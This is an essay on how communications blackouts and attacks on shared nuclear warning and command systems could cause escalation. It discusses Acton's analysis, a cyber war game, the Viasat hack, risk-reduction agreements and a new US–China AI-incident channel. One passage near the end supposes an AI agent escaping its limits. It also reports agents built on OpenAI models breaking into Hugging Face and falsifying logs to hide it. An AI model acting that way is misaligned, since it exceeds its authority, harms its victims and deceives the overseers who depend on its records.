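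Acton gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of these systems, the systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional operations, cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American network with fewer backups, and China, Russia and the United States plan to attack such systems in a conventional war. New weapons can also make a purely nuclear sensor a target in a conventional war. When Acton wrote, only one of the American missile-warning radars, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to matter much in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. If those missiles gain range, other radars will help to detect them, and an enemy will have a reason to destroy those radars too.

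Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them first.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes a conventional attack on its sensors for preparation for a nuclear one.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim fears that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, for example by intercepting missiles, and escalates while it still can.

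Misinterpreted warning is closest to the port battery's problem. Suppose that in a conventional war there is a 1% chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and a 90% chance that an enemy with such plans would attack the warning satellites. If the satellites have no conventional use, an enemy without nuclear plans has little reason to attack them, so assume a 5% chance that it would. By Bayes' rule, an attack on the satellites then raises the probability that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike from 1% to about 15%.

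Now suppose that the satellites also track conventional missiles, so that an enemy without nuclear plans has a 50% chance of attacking them. An attack on the satellites then raises the probability of a coming nuclear strike to only about 1.8%. Entanglement makes such attacks nearly nine times as common in this example, but each one is much weaker evidence of a nuclear strike. Commanders who still rely on the old figures will greatly overestimate the danger.

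This is a good argument for Acton's simplest remedy, which is to teach defence establishments that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose. He also wants a senior official to be responsible for the problem, so that it affects war plans and purchases before a crisis. Education would not remove all of the danger, because a commander who correctly concludes that the attack was conventional has still lost the satellites and will have less evidence for judging the next alarm.

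### Why armed forces attack communications anyway

The military case for these attacks is strong. An army that cannot receive orders or radar data fights badly, and cutting its communications may end a battle with fewer deaths than destroying its units one by one.

Acton's example is the Baltic states, where NATO had only a small force when he wrote. NATO's plan for defending them depended on rapid reinforcement, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give the reinforcements time to arrive. Leaving those systems alone could mean losing the Baltic states. He suggests that stationing a larger force there in advance would reduce the need for such strikes, though Russia would find it provocative.

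Nuclear planners have had another reason to cut an enemy's communications, which is to weaken its retaliation. American officers in the Cold War expected the Soviet Union to open a nuclear attack by hitting Washington, the telephone network and the power grid. The surviving American forces could then have managed only what Bracken calls a ragged response, less damaging than a coordinated one. This reason is much more dangerous than the Baltic one, because such an attack starts a nuclear war.

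An attacker in a conventional war can choose which communications to disrupt. Jamming a single battlefield for an hour poses less risk of escalation than a cyberattack on a national network, even if both stop the same air-defence battery from receiving its orders.

### What nuclear doctrines threaten

Governments have tried to protect their warning and command systems by threatening anyone who attacks them.

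| Document | What it threatens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2018 | Possible nuclear use after a significant non-nuclear attack on nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems | Replaced in 2022 |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, with a deterrent role against a narrow range of strategic attacks besides nuclear ones | No public successor seems to exist, although the administration that wrote it left office in January 2025 |
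| Russian principles of nuclear deterrence, 2020 | Possible nuclear use after hostile action against critical state or military sites, if their loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Replaced in 2024 |
| Russian principles of nuclear deterrence, November 2024 | Keeps that condition, and widens others on conventional attack | In force |

The 2022 American review does not repeat the 2018 review's explicit list, but its wording is broad enough to include a crippling attack on command systems. The Russian condition does not require an explosion, so it could cover a cyberattack. Neither government promises to use nuclear weapons in these cases, which leaves both room for judgement.

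Acton thinks the 2018 threat was disproportionate and that opponents might dismiss it as bluster. IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, argues that deterrence is a poor way to manage cyberattacks, jamming and other non-kinetic threats to nuclear command systems. It recommends that military doctrine assume some compromise of these systems and plan for operating through it.

IDA's advice is also better suited to failures that no enemy caused, such as those from a solar flare or an overheated motor, because threats can deter only deliberate attacks. If a leader has publicly linked the loss of a warning system to nuclear retaliation, an unexplained loss puts more pressure on that leader to blame someone.

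In May 2024, while the 2020 principles were in force, Ukrainian drones damaged a missile-warning radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to one site does not necessarily lead it to carry out the threat. The incident is much weaker evidence of what Russia would do in a war with the United States, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in Russia's radar coverage.

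### A war game about exposed launch links

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond when somebody might cut their nuclear communications. They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state.

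In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: the team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, it learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against it, both, or neither.

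| What the team had been told | Teams on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could cut the neighbour's launch links, and its own were safe | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could cut the other's links | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour could cut its links | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could cut the other's links | 28% | 0% |

Teams that knew their own communications links were vulnerable were no quicker to go on alert in the first scenario than teams without that weakness. Many players on the vulnerable teams said the weakness had made them more cautious, some simply because they doubted that their weapons would work.

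The cyber weapon did more to encourage risk. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30% of the teams without it still planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear communications. Teams often combined the attack with air strikes or special forces, hoping to destroy the neighbour's weapons before it could launch them. Players received nearly identical warnings that the weapon and their own vulnerability were uncertain, but they tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability.

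The percentages are based on small numbers of teams, so they are less reliable than they look. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams and the gap between 41% and 28% is about four. The results are also limited because no opponent responded to the teams' moves.

The more important limit for blackouts is that nobody in the game lost contact with anything. The vulnerable teams knew that an attack was possible and who might carry it out. A cabinet whose screens have just gone dark for no known reason may be less restrained because its members think the attack has already begun. The game therefore tests how people act when they fear a future blackout, and is weak evidence about how they would interpret a real one.

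Some of the vulnerable teams responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or choosing automatic retaliation, which would make a real silence far more dangerous. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. A commander who mistook a relay failure like the one in 1961 for an attack on the command system could then start a nuclear war. Even Perimeter requires signs of nuclear explosions as well as silence.

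Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more willing it becomes to accept risky automation. An attacker who threatens a nuclear opponent's communications may therefore push that opponent towards a fail-deadly system.

Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between them. An attacker would then be less confident of success, and in the game such uncertainty encouraged restraint. Schneider (2026) adds that central hubs make a network efficient but can create a reason for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Spreading a network out would have helped SAC in 1961, but it may reduce the first risk while increasing the second, since engineers can more easily overlook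 a shared weakness in a complicated network.

### Seventy-five days for Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems, immediately cutting off thousands of users in Ukraine, where the armed forces also used the service, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain, the United States and other governments publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later.

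A missile-warning crew with 15 minutes to decide would have had to wait 7,200 times that long for the public accusation. This comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because governments have to agree on the wording and protect their intelligence sources before they make a private conclusion public. American analysts reportedly suspected Russian military hackers by late March, but even a month is far too long to wait when deciding whether to fire.

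Ukraine did not need to wait for the analysts, because Russian missiles and tanks arrived within hours of the outage, making an innocent fault very unlikely. In the earlier formula, the odds of an attack were already high before the silence, and other evidence quickly raised them further. A similar outage in a tense week without an invasion would have been much harder to interpret.

The attack also spilled over into Germany and neighbouring countries, where operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running in automatic mode, which was the right fallback because they could run safely without remote contact, and the operators had time to restore the connections. If those modems had served a nuclear power's warning system, a government outside the war would have had to work out the cause of a communications loss that the attackers may never have intended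 to inflict on it.

### The promises of 1971 and 1989

In 1971, half a century before that attack, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires each to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects. The same duty applies to signs of interference with those systems or with related communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, working groups negotiated the agreement alongside improvements to the Washington–Moscow hotline, and the two governments signed both on 30 September.

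Article 3 would have fitted the solar storm of 1967 well, since it would have required the American government to tell Moscow that something was interfering with American radars. It fits the 1961 blackout less well, because a dead line with no jamming or damage may not count as a sign of interference. The article does not forbid interference, and it leaves the affected government to judge whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

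The duty to report interference can require a state to reveal a weakness. In 1967, a notice to the Soviet Union would have revealed that the United States could not detect incoming missiles, unless the Soviet Union was jamming the radars and already knew. A government that suspects an attack has good reason to keep quiet about a gap in its defences, even when a message might clear up the misunderstanding. It could reduce this risk by reporting interference without saying which radars had stopped working.

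The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covers fewer cases but has a more practical procedure. *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) defines interference with command networks as any action that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems through which a force controls its people and equipment. Each side must take steps to prevent such interference if it could cause injury or damage. A unit that detects interference and believes nearby forces of the other side are causing it "may inform" them. If those forces find that they are the cause, they must quickly stop the interference.

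This procedure lets both sides test whether interference caused a loss of communications. Suppose an American ship loses its radio links near a Russian exercise, and the Russian commander switches off a transmitter. If the links come back, both crews have learned the cause without relying on each other's word. If the commander says he found nothing to switch off, the Americans still don't know whether he is honest, but they have a reason to check their own equipment.

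The agreement applies only in peacetime and when the two forces are close to each other. Its definition of equipment excludes spacecraft, so it would not have covered the satellites that were dazzled in 1975. It probably wouldn't cover a cyberattack launched from another continent either. An article on Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US–Russian relations, suggests the clause on command networks as a model for new rules about cyber incidents. Acton goes further and proposes a norm against any cyber interference with command systems and an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, but he expects both to be very hard to define and carry out.

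### Who is bound

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the main arrangements as still in force in January 2020. Neither government seems to have announced a withdrawal since, but that does not prove that officials still use them.

| Arrangement | Parties | What it does about a silence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Russia | Carries urgent messages, with no general duty to send one | In force in January 2020 |
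| Agreement on nuclear risk, 1971 | United States, Russia | Requires notice of dangerous interference with warning systems | In force in January 2020 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | United States, Russia | Carry routine notices, with no crisis role | In force in January 2020 |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | United States, Russia | Permits a report of interference, and requires the side causing it to stop | In force in January 2020; either side may leave on six months' notice |
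| AI-incident channel, 2026 | United States, China | Not yet defined in public | Announced in September 2026 |

Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. China is not a party to the 1971 or 1989 agreement, so neither would apply in a crisis over Taiwan. The New START treaty, which barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites each relied on to check the other's compliance, expired in February 2026.

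Some useful contacts have already lapsed. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock, to exchange information about worrying cyber incidents. They suspended the related working group after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, according to Russia Matters. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the two presidents was not in use.

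### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced their channel after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council referred to AI incidents. Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November. Neither statement defines an incident, requires incidents to be reported or sets a deadline for reporting them.

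In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the United States and China would each first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need to employ technical staff to do it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should be told quickly if either kind of incident affected nuclear command systems.

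The channel could fill a gap by covering cases where an AI agent escapes its limits and disables a communications network. The victim could easily mistake this for an attack ordered by a government, though it is neither that nor an ordinary fault. A prompt message from the other capital might prevent the mistake.

The other government may not know whether its own systems are responsible, though. VOA cites the case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For that week, an American official asked about the attack could have sincerely but wrongly denied that any American system was involved. Rules for the channel should therefore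 let a government report that it is investigating, without requiring it to admit or deny responsibility.

### Sending a notice when the lines are down

A hotline helps only if it survives whatever caused the silence. The 1963 line began as a teleprinter circuit through cables across Europe, and the 1971 improvements added satellite links so that a damaged cable would not cut off the two capitals. Operators send test messages every hour to check that the line works. No hotline can withstand every failure. An attack on satellites could disable one route, and a power failure at one end could disable all of them.

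The 1989 agreement covers failed communications for units that are near each other. Its first annex states that a lack of radio contact can increase the danger, and lists common frequencies that the two sides agree to test. Crews who can't make contact by radio should use visual signals and try to reach other units of their own forces, which can pass a message through the agreed channels. These measures would not help a warning centre thousands of kilometres from the other side's forces.

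*Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, 2020) describes a workshop whose participants assumed that communications will break down in a nuclear crisis. They proposed a new hotline, CATALINK, which would give each leader a simple device, the "puck", and connect the devices over a separate network. Separate equipment is sensible, but leaders would have to practise using it, and trust it, before they needed it.

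Messages can be delayed even when the line works. On 11 September 2001 it took 14 minutes to add one American official to an American conference call. A message to another capital also needs approval and translation, and someone has to pass it on to the people watching the screens. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators.

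A government asked about a jammed radar will deny responsibility whether or not it did the jamming, so a denial alone barely changes the estimated odds of an attack. Evidence that the other side can check is more useful. If Soviet officers had been able to say in 1967 that their own radars had been disrupted at the same minute as the American ones, the Americans could have compared the times with their records of the solar burst.

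An unanswered call is harder to interpret. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call between the two defence ministers, according to the Pentagon. The line worked, but China chose not to talk. In a future crisis, an American official might mistake a power cut in Beijing for another refusal. An agreement that requires notice of interference creates a similar problem, because a government that expects a notice may read its absence as an admission of guilt. The rules for any channel should specify that a missing reply has no agreed meaning and name a second route to try.

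States can send some notices before anything fails. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), which studies launch notifications, also collects agreements between other pairs of states, including India and Pakistan. Such notice helps an operator explain an object on the screen. Governments could also announce planned work on a hotline or a shared communications satellite, so that the other side expects the silence. They would be less willing to announce when a warning radar will be switched off, since an enemy could time an attack for then.
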